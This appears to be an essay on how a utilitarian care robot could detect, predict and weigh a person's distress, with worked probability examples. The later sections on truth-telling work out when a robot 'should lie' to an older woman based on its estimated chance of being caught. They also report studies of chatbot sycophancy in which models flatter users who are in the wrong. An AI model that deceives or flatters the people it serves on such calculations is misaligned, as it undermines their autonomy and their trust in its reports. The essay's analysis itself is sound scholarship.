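Suppose a detector flags 90% of the minutes in which the woman is distressed and wrongly flags only 10% of the minutes in which she isn't. This is fairly accurate, and much better than Renz and colleagues' models were with strangers. The robot takes 1,000 one-minute readings in a day, and she is distressed during 10 of those minutes. The detector then raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, because it wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 calm minutes. The probability that she is distressed, given an alarm, is:

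P(distressed | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

The same detector does much better when distress is more common:

| Share of minutes with distress | Correct alarms per 1,000 readings | False alarms per 1,000 readings | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 14% |

A utilitarian robot should weight the possible outcomes by these probabilities instead of treating each alarm as proof of distress. Suppose backing away and apologising gains 3 points when the woman is distressed and loses 0.5 when she isn't. Responding to an alarm then loses about 0.2 points on average in the top row and gains 2.5 in the bottom row.

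If the detector's errors were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would cut the share of alarms that are false from 92% to 55% in the top row. But a detector that misclassifies the effort of climbing stairs as fear will probably do so again a minute later.

The robot could instead take readings only when distress is likely, such as just after it has blocked a door or spoken in the dark. If four in ten such moments upset the person, most alarms would be correct. The robot would miss distress with other causes, such as a cruel telephone call, but it would be better at detecting the distress it causes, and it would watch the person much less.

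### The costs of watching

Detection can itself cause distress. A woman who knows that a machine is scoring her face may stop crying in her own home, or fake a cheerful expression that makes the data inaccurate. If the robot responds to her tension by watching more closely, it will make her more tense. The robot's utilitarian calculation should include the discomfort of being watched, and a reading can justify that discomfort only if it could change what the robot does. For example, the robot gains nothing by measuring her pulse if it will turn on the light and speak softly whatever the result.

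Turning off the emotion software would solve only part of the problem. Rosén, Billing and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* that a robot often needs its cameras and microphones to work at all, so it may collect sensitive data without anyone intending it. People may not realise that a robot's "eyes" are recording them. Even a log of when the robot is active can reveal when the house is empty.

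Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines, so it doesn't allow employers to monitor employees' general stress levels. The Act's preamble lists the doubtful science as one reason for concern, since expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person.

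The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a program that infers a mood only from the content of a written message. It also does not cover one that detects pain or fatigue, because the Act treats these as physical states. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. Whoever deploys such a system must tell the people exposed to it, except in some law-enforcement uses.

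The ban therefore wouldn't normally stop a home robot from reading the woman's face. But if a paid carer comes every morning, the house is also a workplace, and a robot that inferred the carer's emotions could fall under the ban. To avoid this, the robot would have to tell the two women apart and analyse only the one receiving care, or switch off its emotion detection whenever the carer was there, even when the carer was helping the woman out of bed and the woman was frightened.

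## Predicting how an action will affect someone's mind

To choose between warning the woman, waking her daughter and blocking the doorway, the robot has to compare the mental states that each action would cause. Even a perfect detector would only measure the woman's present state, and the robot can only observe the result of the action it takes.

A robot learns slowly from experience how its actions affect someone, because it only sees reactions to the actions it takes. If it warns a woman every night for a month, it observes thirty reactions to a warning and none to a blocked door. It could block the door a few times to see how she reacts, but the test itself might humiliate her. Most of the probabilities in its calculation therefore have to come from a model of how people react.

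### From a blocked door to a lasting effect

According to appraisal theory, emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event, so the same event can upset one person and please another. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to divide the process into steps. A situation leads to thoughts about it, the thoughts lead to a judgement, and the judgement leads to an emotion. The judgement covers how much the event matters to the person, how certain she is about it, whether it fits her goals, how much control she has, and who is responsible. A robot also needs to predict how long the emotion will last, because the harm depends partly on its duration.

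Suppose the robot blocks the kitchen doorway on the same night in two houses. Ruth, a retired ward sister who has run her own home for fifty years, lives in one. Ellen, who fell in her kitchen last winter and lay on the floor for nine hours, lives in the other.

| Step | Ruth | Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The robot blocks the doorway at 2 a.m. | The robot blocks the doorway at 2 a.m. |
| Belief | Her daughter told it to keep her out | It has detected a wet floor |
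| Judgement | She no longer runs her own house, and she can't make the robot move | It is keeping her from another fall, and it will move if she asks |
| Feeling | Humiliation, and anger at her daughter | Relief, and slight irritation about the tea |
| Lasting effect | The anger returns whenever she passes the door | After a month of such nights, she is afraid to enter the kitchen without the robot |

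A robot that considered only Ellen's relief each night would miss that she is gradually losing the confidence to use her own kitchen.

The robot can also change the belief instead of the event. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Ruth blames her daughter if the robot blocks the doorway silently, but only a 20% chance if the floor really is wet and the robot says so. Suppose also that she has an 80% chance of feeling humiliated if she blames her daughter and a 30% chance if she doesn't. The robot can then calculate:

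P(humiliated | a) = Σ_b P(b | a) × P(humiliated | b)

Here a is the action and b is what she believes about it. Silence gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%, and the explanation gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%, assuming the voice itself doesn't frighten her.

Each further step adds another set of probabilities and another chance of error. A robot that got each of four steps right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 41% of the time. But some errors would not change the final prediction. If Ruth would be just as angry with the manufacturer as with her daughter, the robot can be wrong about whom she blames and still predict her anger.

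### What the robot would have to know

Ruth's goals are probably easier to learn than her beliefs. She can explain once that she wants to make her own tea, but a phone call may change her belief about who controls the robot.

Her history matters too. If an aunt used to lock her in a room when she was a child, a blocked door may terrify her, and the robot couldn't predict this from her medical records. She may never have told anyone, and she has no obligation to tell a robot. Her relationship with her daughter also affects how she interprets the robot's behaviour, so she could see the same blocked doorway as considerate after a pleasant weekend together but spiteful after a quarrel.

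Culture affects which interpretation comes to mind first. Some families see a daughter who supervises her mother at night as showing respect, while others see her as treating her mother like a child. A robot could start by assuming that Ruth shares her community's usual view, but it should quickly drop that assumption if she disagrees, since people differ a great deal within any culture.

Adaptation, or how people get used to what happens to them, may be the hardest thing to model. Ruth might be furious for a week and then stop caring, or she might become a little more resigned each month, and the two cases could look identical on the first night.

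### How well people forecast their own distress

The robot could ask Ruth in advance how she would feel about a blocked door. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts and have found that people make systematic mistakes in them, especially about how long their feelings will last.

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reported six studies of more than a thousand people, and in all six, people overestimated how long their distress would last. In one study, people who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared their answers with the happiness of people who had been through one. Other studies covered academics who failed to get a permanent post, voters whose candidate lost, and rejected job applicants.

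Gilbert and colleagues suggest several reasons why people overestimate how long distress will last. People may picture the wrong event or hold false theories about what hurts. They may expect the worst in order to brace themselves. They may start from their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. They also tend to think only about the event, forgetting that work, friends and meals will take up most of their attention. The researchers focus on another reason, that people overlook their own "psychological immune system", the habits of mind by which they excuse failures and find advantages in misfortunes. Participants predicted equally lasting distress whether or not the situation gave them much chance to use these habits.

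These habits seem to work best when nobody draws attention to them. A man can persuade himself that he never loved his former wife until a friend mentions the sonnets he wrote to her. A robot that predicted Ruth would decide she never really wanted tea at night might undo that adaptation by congratulating her on it.

According to *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. Their errors are about how intense the feeling will be and how long it will last, both for themselves and for other people. In one study in the review, dialysis patients rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. But the healthy people predicted a mood of −0.4 if they were patients, while the patients predicted 1.2 if they were healthy.

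Adaptation also varies with the kind of harm. The review cites research in which people adapted more to paraplegia than to depression, although most respondents expected the reverse. A person with a disability can think about other things for much of the day, but depression affects thinking itself. Another study found that patients with a reversible ostomy, an operation on the bowel, were less satisfied with their lives than patients with an irreversible one, perhaps because hope of a reversal kept them from getting used to it. If the same is true of restrictions at home, Ruth might adapt better to a kitchen that is always closed at night than to one that the robot closes when it calculates a high risk. A robot that counted only distress would then have a reason to make the restriction permanent. Many desire theorists would object that she still wants to use her kitchen, even if she has calmly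 accepted that she can't.

Later researchers doubt that people overestimate their feelings as often as this suggests. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls that conclusion "too simple", because some studies have found underestimates and others accurate forecasts. Levine and colleagues trace much of the apparent error to the questions researchers ask. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, their research found that people forecast their feelings about an event better than they forecast how they will feel in general. If researchers ask someone how she will feel two months after a break-up, she may describe how she will feel when she thinks about the break-up. If they later ask how happy she is overall, her answer will differ from her forecast even if the forecast was right.

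This dispute gives the robot some reason to ask Ruth. She may accurately predict how angry she will be when she finds the robot in the doorway. But a utilitarian robot also needs to know how much worse her life will go overall, and people seem to predict that less accurately.

### What to train the model on

The easiest way to build a model of people's reactions is to describe situations to volunteers and ask how upset they would be. If designers had done this for dialysis with the healthy people in the study, the model would have predicted that dialysis lowers a person's mood by 1.2 points. That is twelve times the measured difference of 0.1 points between patients and healthy people. Patients may have come to use the scale differently, which would make the real difference larger than measured, but probably not twelve times larger.

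Designers can't correct this by dividing every forecast of distress by the same number, because people also underestimate some psychological harms. In another study in the institute's review, charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate the importance of physical needs at 8.84 out of 10 and psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.81. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. A robot trained on the donors' answers would have given psychological needs too little weight relative to physical ones.

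People can also overestimate how badly others will react. *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* reports two studies of 1,865 American adults, who predicted how others would respond to controversial findings in behavioural science. They consistently overestimated harmful reactions and underestimated helpful ones, even when the researchers rewarded accuracy. Reactions to a scientific finding may be a poor guide to reactions to a robot, but designers who ask the public how an old woman would react to a barred door could easily get similarly exaggerated answers.

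Reports from people who live with the robot would be better evidence if researchers collect them repeatedly, because memories are less reliable. Kidney patients in one study remembered their quality of life before a transplant as much lower than they had rated it at the time, which made the operation look more beneficial than it was. The questions should also cover life in general as well as the robot, since someone who has just been thinking about the barred door may give it too much weight.

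Even this method can miss the people whom the robot upsets most, because they may return it after a week, leaving the designers with a year of data from people who didn't mind it. Researchers would have to follow up with those who returned it.

### Unpredictable people and predictable groups

The cases of Ruth and Ellen show why Zeelenberg and Kogler consider psychological harm too unpredictable to prevent. A robot that knew only their ages, the time of day and the state of the kitchen floor would make the same prediction for both and be badly wrong about one of them.

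Preventing harm doesn't always require predicting who will suffer it. Seat belts save lives even though nobody can predict which drivers will crash. If a manufacturer learned that blocked doors humiliated three in ten of its customers, it could remove the feature without being able to identify any of them.

If susceptibility is measurable, as Heath holds, a robot can make predictions that are more specific than a group average but less specific than a prediction for one person. Suppose 100 people each own one of these robots, and a fall counts as −100 points. Blocking the doorway cuts each person's chance of a fall from 5% to 1%, a gain of 4 points. It also humiliates 30 of them, which counts as −10 points for each, and doesn't bother the rest. The average gain is 4 − 3 = 1 point, so a robot that can predict only the average effect blocks the doorway for everybody.

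Now suppose a questionnaire identifies 40 susceptible people. Blocking the doorway would humiliate 60% of them but only 10% of the other 60, so on average it loses 2 points for a susceptible person and gains 3 for anyone else.

| What the robot can predict | For whom it blocks the doorway | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average reaction | All 100 people | 100 |
| Each person's susceptibility | The 60 less susceptible people | 180 |
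| Each person's actual reaction | The 70 people who don't mind | 280 |

With the questionnaire, the robot still humiliates 6 people and withholds protection from 16 who wouldn't have minded being protected. Zeelenberg and Kogler are right that the robot can't reliably predict an individual's reaction, but using the questionnaire prevents 24 of the 30 humiliations and, on these figures, raises the total gain by 80%.

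But susceptibility can change. Noto La Diega, Clubbs Coldron and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Cyborg-Consumers in the Internet of Bodies*, criticise consumer law for relying on "the average consumer" and on inherent vulnerabilities such as age and disability. They want protections that also recognise vulnerability arising from context and relationships. A questionnaire that Ruth filled in when the robot arrived would not reflect the effect of last night's quarrel with her daughter.

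Legislators face a similar choice between the average person and the most sensitive one. Discussing the United Kingdom's draft online safety law, the media-law blog Inforrm (2021) warned that companies might have to assess risks as if every user were the most sensitive. It described an alternative, which is to base the law on a hypothetical reader with a defined level of sensitivity. A home robot might never speak at night if it assumed the greatest possible sensitivity, but it would block Ruth's doorway if it assumed an average person. Since the robot lives with a particular person, it can start from the average and adjust its predictions as it learns about her.

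### Simulating a person before acting

A few robots already predict what a person will do and choose their own actions accordingly. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested one in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with a second small humanoid robot playing the human. The experimenters designated one of the arena's two destinations as dangerous.

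About once a second, the ethical robot worked out from the direction of the other robot's gaze which destination it was heading for. It then considered up to five places where it could go itself, including points along the other robot's path, and simulated where both robots would end up in each case. It scored the human stand-in's safety by the formula:

Safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the stand-in's predicted final distance from the danger, in metres. The score is 0.08 at the danger and 0.92 half a metre away. The robot switched to the best option only if that option's score beat the next best by at least 0.2, which stopped the robot from switching back and forth over tiny differences.

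When the stand-in walked towards the danger, the robot stepped into its path and stopped it, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the stand-in got. In another experiment, the stand-in first ordered the robot to go to the other destination. The robot disobeyed and blocked the stand-in's path, then carried out the order once the stand-in had stopped.

This is a simple version of blocking the kitchen doorway, and it worked because a robot with simple behaviour stood in for the human. In the robot's model, the stand-in walks in a straight line, is less safe near the danger, stops within half a metre of the other robot, and prefers that robot to obey its orders. Only the last assumption concerns anything like a state of mind, and the robot ignored that preference whenever the predicted safety score was 0.75 or lower. The robot could reliably predict that the stand-in would stop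 because both robots ran a program that made them stop. Ruth might push past the robot instead, and the model has no variable for how she would feel if she stopped.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could simulate emotions too, but they call an adequate model of the human potentially the most challenging part of the design. They expect designers to manage by matching the model to what a particular robot does. A nursing robot called RIBA, for example, uses a model of the body to estimate a person's comfort while lifting her out of bed. This works less well for a robot blocking a door. Standing in a doorway is a simpler action than lifting a person, but Ruth's reaction depends on fifty years of running her own house.

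### Language models as forecasters

Language models could supply some of this missing knowledge, since their training text contains many accounts of how people reacted to things. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports close agreement between the models' ratings and people's. This suggests that models may be able to predict a typical reaction, though not necessarily Ruth's.

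*CAREBench* is a harder test. A thousand people in the United States and the United Kingdom described a recent emotional experience, explained their thoughts about it, rated it on 22 questions and chose the emotions they had felt. For half of the stories, five other people read only the story and tried to guess the writer's answers. Sun and colleagues then gave six language models the same task.

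The best models often did better than the human readers. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 for naming negative emotions and GPT-5.2 scored 0.63, compared with 0.56 for people. These models did worse than people at naming positive emotions, which could make a robot miss the benefits of an action. Across the models, judgements of control, certainty and responsibility were the least accurate. Ruth and Ellen differ on control and responsibility, since Ruth can't make the robot move and blames her daughter.

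*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found a related weakness in how models interpreted invented stories. The models relied on fixed associations, such as linking unfairness to anger, whatever the details of the situation. Such a model might predict that Ruth will be angry at an unfair restriction and miss that she is mainly ashamed.

The models in *CAREBench* predicted people's ratings better when given the writers' own explanations of what they were thinking. Most became less accurate when they generated the explanations themselves. A robot would therefore probably gain more from asking Ruth what she thinks the blocked door means than from reasoning about it for longer. Sun and colleagues also asked open-weight models to reproduce the disagreements between the five readers of each story. The models did little better than chance at identifying which questions people would disagree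 about, and adding each reader's age, background and personality gave inconsistent results.

Newer models may do better, but the test is easier than the robot's task. The writers had already lived through the events and chosen which details to include, whereas the robot must predict a reaction to something that hasn't happened. The test also doesn't cover how long the feelings lasted, which people themselves find especially hard to predict.

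### Knowledge that can serve harm

Better predictions also create a danger. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield had a robot help a stand-in for a human choose between two buttons, only one of which brought a reward. The robot predicted the stand-in's choice from its movements and pointed out the right button when the stand-in was heading for the wrong one. In further experiments, the same ability let a robot compete with the stand-in or work against it. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the knowledge a robot needs to protect people can always be used to harm them, and that engineers can't prevent this without laws and regulation.

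The danger is greater when the knowledge concerns someone's mind. A model of what humiliates Ruth would help anyone who wanted to humiliate her, and a model of when she is lonely would help a company that wanted to sell her something. Designers can reduce the risk by having the robot store only what its decisions require. It could store the instruction never to block the kitchen door, but not the fact that Ruth's aunt locked her in a room. Without that fact, though, it would have no reason to avoid blocking the bathroom door too.

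## When sparing feelings conflicts with telling the truth

A robot that can predict how an answer will make someone feel can also work out which false answer would hurt them least. Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Liar!", reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), is about this problem. A manufacturing fault produces a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. Herbie must obey the First Law, which forbids it to injure people or let them come to harm, and it knows exactly what would hurt their feelings.

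### Herbie's lies

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, secretly loves a younger colleague, Milton Ashe, but thinks she is too old and plain for him. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her, and that the pretty young woman who once visited him at work is only his cousin. Calvin starts wearing make-up. Then Ashe tells her that he is going to marry the visitor. When she confronts Herbie, it tries to comfort her with another lie, that she is dreaming and Ashe really does love her.

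Herbie also lies to Peter Bogert, a mathematician who hopes to become director. It tells him that the director, Alfred Lanning, has already resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. The next day, Bogert insults Lanning to his face, Lanning suspends him, and the two men go to Herbie for the truth. Either answer would hurt one of them, so Herbie falls silent.

Calvin realises that Herbie has been telling everyone what they want to hear, because any other answer would hurt them. In revenge, she confronts the robot with a dilemma. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong when the company built Herbie, but their pride would suffer if a machine solved the problem for them, so Herbie would hurt them whether or not it answered. Calvin repeats this until Herbie screams and breaks down permanently.

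### Which faults a calculation repairs

One of Herbie's faults is considering only the immediate effect of an answer. In Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers describes this as a failure to foresee the greater harm when the truth comes out. Herbie could read Ashe's mind, so it could have known about the wedding. A utilitarian calculation includes later harms, but designers can reintroduce the fault by discounting the future too steeply. If the robot's planner multiplies the value of each outcome by 0.9 for every day of delay, a harm 30 days away counts for about 4% of its full value.

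Herbie also gives no weight to deception itself. If Ashe had moved abroad before announcing his engagement, Calvin might have gone on believing for years that he loved her. Adding up harms doesn't settle whether that would have been bad for her. Hedonists count only what she feels, whereas many desire theorists and objective-list theorists would also count the deception. The calculation includes deception only if somebody assigns it a value.

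Herbie breaks down for a different reason. The First Law forbids every option he has left and gives him no way to choose the least bad one. A utilitarian robot wouldn't have this problem. Suppose Lanning and Bogert would lose 2 points each if they heard the solution from a machine, and 3 points each if they didn't hear it. The robot would tell them, because a total loss of 4 points is better than a loss of 6. If the totals were equal, it could choose either option.

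### One day and one month

Suppose Ruth's daughter cancels a Sunday visit. The robot has heard the daughter say on the phone that she can't face another afternoon of quarrelling. Ruth asks why her daughter isn't coming, and the robot can either tell her the truth or say that the car has broken down.

If the robot tells the truth, Ruth loses 6 points on the first day and another 4 over the rest of the month. If it lies, she loses nothing unless she finds out. In that case she loses 20 points: 10 for the original hurt, 4 for the lie, and 6 because she stops believing the robot's warnings about wet floors, which raises her chance of a fall (still counted as −100) by six percentage points. Each day, there is a 3% chance that she finds out, perhaps because a neighbour mentions seeing the car, so the chance over 30 days is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%.

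| | Over one day | Over one month |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | −6 | −10 |
| Chance that Ruth discovers the lie | 3% | 60% |
| Lie | 0.03 × (−20) = −0.6 | 0.6 × (−20) = −12 |

The lie is much better over one day but worse over a month. To find the probability of discovery at which the two are equal, let T be the utility of telling the truth, K the utility of the lie if Ruth never finds out, and D its utility if she does. The lie has an expected utility of (1 − p) × K + p × D, where p is the probability of discovery. Setting this equal to T gives:

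p\* = (K − T) / (K − D)

Here p\* is (0 + 10) / (0 + 20), or 50%. The robot should lie if discovery is less likely than that and tell the truth if it is more likely.

This makes the robot's honesty depend on very small differences. A 50% chance over 30 days corresponds to a daily chance of about 2.3%. If the daily chance were 2% instead of 3%, the lie would cause an expected 9 points of harm over the month, less than the truth would. The robot can hardly estimate the chance of a neighbour gossiping that precisely. It will also lie too often if it overestimates how long the truth would hurt, as people tend to when they forecast distress.

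A designer who thinks deception is bad for Ruth even if she never discovers it can subtract a fixed amount, w, from both K and D, whereas a hedonist would set w at zero. Subtracting w changes the threshold to (K − w − T) / (K − D). If w is 4 points, the threshold falls from 50% to 30%, and if w is more than 10, the robot should never tell this lie.

The example may also underestimate the harm from discovery. Kuipers points out that people are slow to trust a robot and quick to stop, and that if many robots are exact copies, people who lose trust in one could lose trust in all of them. Suppose that newspapers report one in a hundred discovered lies, and that each report harms 10,000 other owners by a tenth of a point each. That adds an expected loss of 10 points to every discovery, which lowers the original threshold from 50% to 33%.

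### Badly sorted pills

People act on what they believe, so a lie can also do harm that nobody traces back to it. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked about two tasks, only one of which could make deception dangerous. In that task, an older adult is sorting pills, and deception might keep the person from giving up in frustration. In the other, a child is playing the board game Connect Four, and the other player could let the child win by playing badly or allowing the child to cheat.

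The researchers surveyed 100 members of the public through an online work platform, and 22 of the 30 ethics experts they invited responded. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to several ethical theories, including utilitarianism, and could say they were uncertain.

Members of the public were significantly less willing to accept deception in the pill task than in the game when the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. The experts' answers differed significantly in the same direction under utilitarianism (p = 0.002), Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, but not under social justice theory. When each person had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care.

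The results for a single mistake are weak evidence that people judge small errors differently. On an exact test of this kind, six experts distinguishing between the two tasks, all in the same direction, would give the p-value of 0.031 reported for the ethics of care. Five would give the 0.0625 reported for Kantian ethics, so one more expert could have made that result significant. The two tasks also differ in the danger, the person's age and the kind of deception, so the survey can't show which of these mattered.

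A utilitarian does have a good reason to treat the tasks differently. Suppose falsely praising the older adult's sorting would spare 3 points of frustration but leave a 10% chance of a medication error that does 100 points of harm. Then K is −10 and T is −3, so p\* is negative, and the robot should tell the truth even if it could keep the lie secret forever. It could still praise the person's patience, if the praise is sincere, while pointing out the misplaced pills.

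### A husband who will be home soon

Some people approve of a robot's lie even though they recognise it as deception. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 507 online participants one of three short stories. In one, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house. In the third, a robot in a shop complains that carrying a couch will make it sore, although it can't feel anything.

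Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100, and the researchers kept 498 people in the sample after screening out incomplete or irrelevant answers:

| Story | Average approval | "Yes, this is deceptive" | People who thought it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | +22.7 | 93 of 169 | 10 |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 117 of 161 | 58 |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 92 of 166 | 38 |

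When asked to justify the lie to Maria, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. But approval ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people must have disapproved. Most participants who read about the filming also blamed someone other than the robot, usually the owner or manager of the house.

The stories differ in so many ways that the ratings can't show exactly why people preferred the lie told to Maria. The participants, whose average age was 37, were also judging a lie told to somebody else. Still, the formula gives a plausible reason for their approval. Maria forgets her husband's death, so she would grieve again each time the robot told her. If each time subtracts 10 points and she asks three times a day, telling the truth subtracts 900 points over 30 days. Maria is also unlikely to discover the lie, as Ruth might discover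 hers, because Maria can't remember the facts that would expose it.

But "soon" may also hurt Maria if she spends the evening waiting by the window. In the story, the robot has a reason not to ignore her question, since she will probably ask again. Instead of ignoring it or lying, the robot could ask her to tell it about her husband, which would neither break the news nor create a false hope.

### Flattery that people prefer

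Chatbots already tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models did this and how it affected people who asked for advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 online posts about personal conflicts where other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

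The Decoder reported an example from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the person's actions or not to. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

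The other two experiments used invented conflicts and showed larger effects. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read an unflattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but flattery affected their judgement just as much when they thought a machine had written it.

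These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. All the participants were in the United States, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in the paper's 2025 preprint that they deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts for the live chats. Newer models may also flatter less than the ones tested, which would make flattery less common but wouldn't change how it affects people.

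People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. A home robot trained on the ratings Ruth gave right after each answer could therefore develop Herbie's short time horizon without a First Law. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers already train models for immediate satisfaction, and that flattery may be good for business. Ruth may never notice the flattery, since many participants called the flattering models "objective" or "honest".

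Flattery can also look better if the robot counts only its user. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her daughter, and the robot tells Ruth she was entirely in the right. This pleases Ruth by 2 points but cuts the chance that they make up from 60% to 50%. If making up is worth 15 points to each of them, each loses an expected 1.5 points. Ruth still gains 0.5 points overall, so a robot that serves only her should flatter her. But the total for both women is −1, so a utilitarian robot should not.

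### Whether a robot should tell kind lies

The best argument for kind deception is that banning it can be cruel. If a robot must never deceive anyone, then whenever Maria asks about her husband, it has to either tell her again that he is dead or avoid the question. According to *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), deception can be ethical in many situations from a utilitarian perspective. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious about machines that pretend to care about people, treating the pretence as deceptive and therefore problematic unless a large enough gain in utility outweighs it.

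A strong utilitarian argument against kind lies is that they make true reassurance less believable. Suppose 10% of Ruth's medical results are bad, and the robot always tells her the results are good. If she knows this, its reassurance leaves her 90% confident that a result is good, as she was before she asked. The robot can no longer comfort her in the nine cases out of ten when nothing is wrong. This happens once she learns that her robot lies to spare people's feelings, even if she never catches it in a particular lie.

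Another argument against lying is that the robot makes the decision for Ruth. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), which discusses bots in experiments, describes deception as intentionally circumventing a person's autonomy. Ruth can't object to a lie while she believes it, as she could to a blocked door. The robot also estimates its chance of being caught, and does so on behalf of a manufacturer that may profit from her trust. Designers could reduce both problems by asking her beforehand which lies she would accept. Someone in the early stages of dementia, for example, might accept lies about her husband's death but never about her money.

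A rule from experimental psychology might also help. Researchers may deceive participants if the benefits justify it, but they must tell them afterwards. If a home robot followed this rule, the person would always find out about a lie, so lying would be worthwhile only if the truth would hurt less later. Suppose Ruth asks about a bad test result at two in the morning. Hearing it alone would cause her 10 points of harm. Hearing it from her daughter at breakfast, and learning that the robot had lied, would cause her 8, so the lie would be worthwhile.

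The robot could get most of that benefit without lying by suggesting that they talk about it in the morning. In surveys described in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, researchers and participants considered omission more acceptable than explicit deception. But if the robot puts off the conversation only when the news is bad, Ruth will soon learn that a delay means bad news. To avoid this, the robot would have to refuse to discuss test results at night even when they were good, which would leave her to worry needlessly until morning.

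## Putting bodily and psychological harm on one scale

Every calculation so far has used invented numbers, such as −100 for a fall and −10 for a humiliation. Health economists have spent decades estimating real ones, because a health service with a limited budget has to choose between, say, hip replacements and treatment for depression. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health or its equivalent. They give each condition a health-state weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead, and multiply it by time:

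QALYs lost = weight × years

A condition with a weight of 0.2 therefore takes away one QALY over five years, whether it is physical or psychological. Economists often report the remaining quality of life instead, so 0.2 appears in many tables as 0.8. Cloos also gave death a fixed place on the Utilibot's scale, which runs from −1000 to +1000. But he based the other points on vital signs, whereas QALY weights come from people's answers to questions.

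### How a condition gets its weight

In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years with a condition, such as moderate anxiety, and then dying. The interviewer offers her fewer years in full health instead, and changes the number until she has no preference. If she thinks 8.5 healthy years are as good as ten with anxiety, she would give up 15% of her time to avoid it, so the anxiety has a weight of 0.15. In a standard gamble, she imagines risking death instead of giving up years. If the highest risk of death she would accept for a cure is 15%, the weight is again 0.15.

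Researchers can't ask people about every combination of symptoms, so they ask about a sample and estimate the rest. *Using Happiness to Value Health* (Dolan, 2011) describes how researchers did this in Britain for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. With three possible answers per question, it distinguishes 243 states of health. The researchers interviewed 3,395 people about 13 of these states, and used the 2,997 complete sets of answers to estimate weights for all 243. People could say that a state was worse than immediate death, which gave it a weight above 1.

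The SF-36, a longer questionnaire that is almost identical to the RAND survey Cloos chose for Utilibot 2.0, needs an extra step. A patient's answers first place her at a level on each of six dimensions: physical functioning, limits on her daily role, social functioning, pain, mental health and vitality. These levels combine into 18,000 possible states. In standard gambles, 611 people valued 249 of them, and researchers used the results to estimate how much each level takes from full health. A robot could then turn Ruth's questionnaire into a weight by looking up six numbers and adding them.

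*Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries* explains that the Global Burden of Disease study bases its weights on paired comparisons, in which people pick the healthier of two states. The larger the majority, the further apart the weights. If 95% of people consider mild hearing loss healthier than acute schizophrenia, the two conditions get very different weights, but if opinion splits evenly, the weights are nearly equal. Further questions, about which of two health programmes does more good, place the weights on a scale that includes death.

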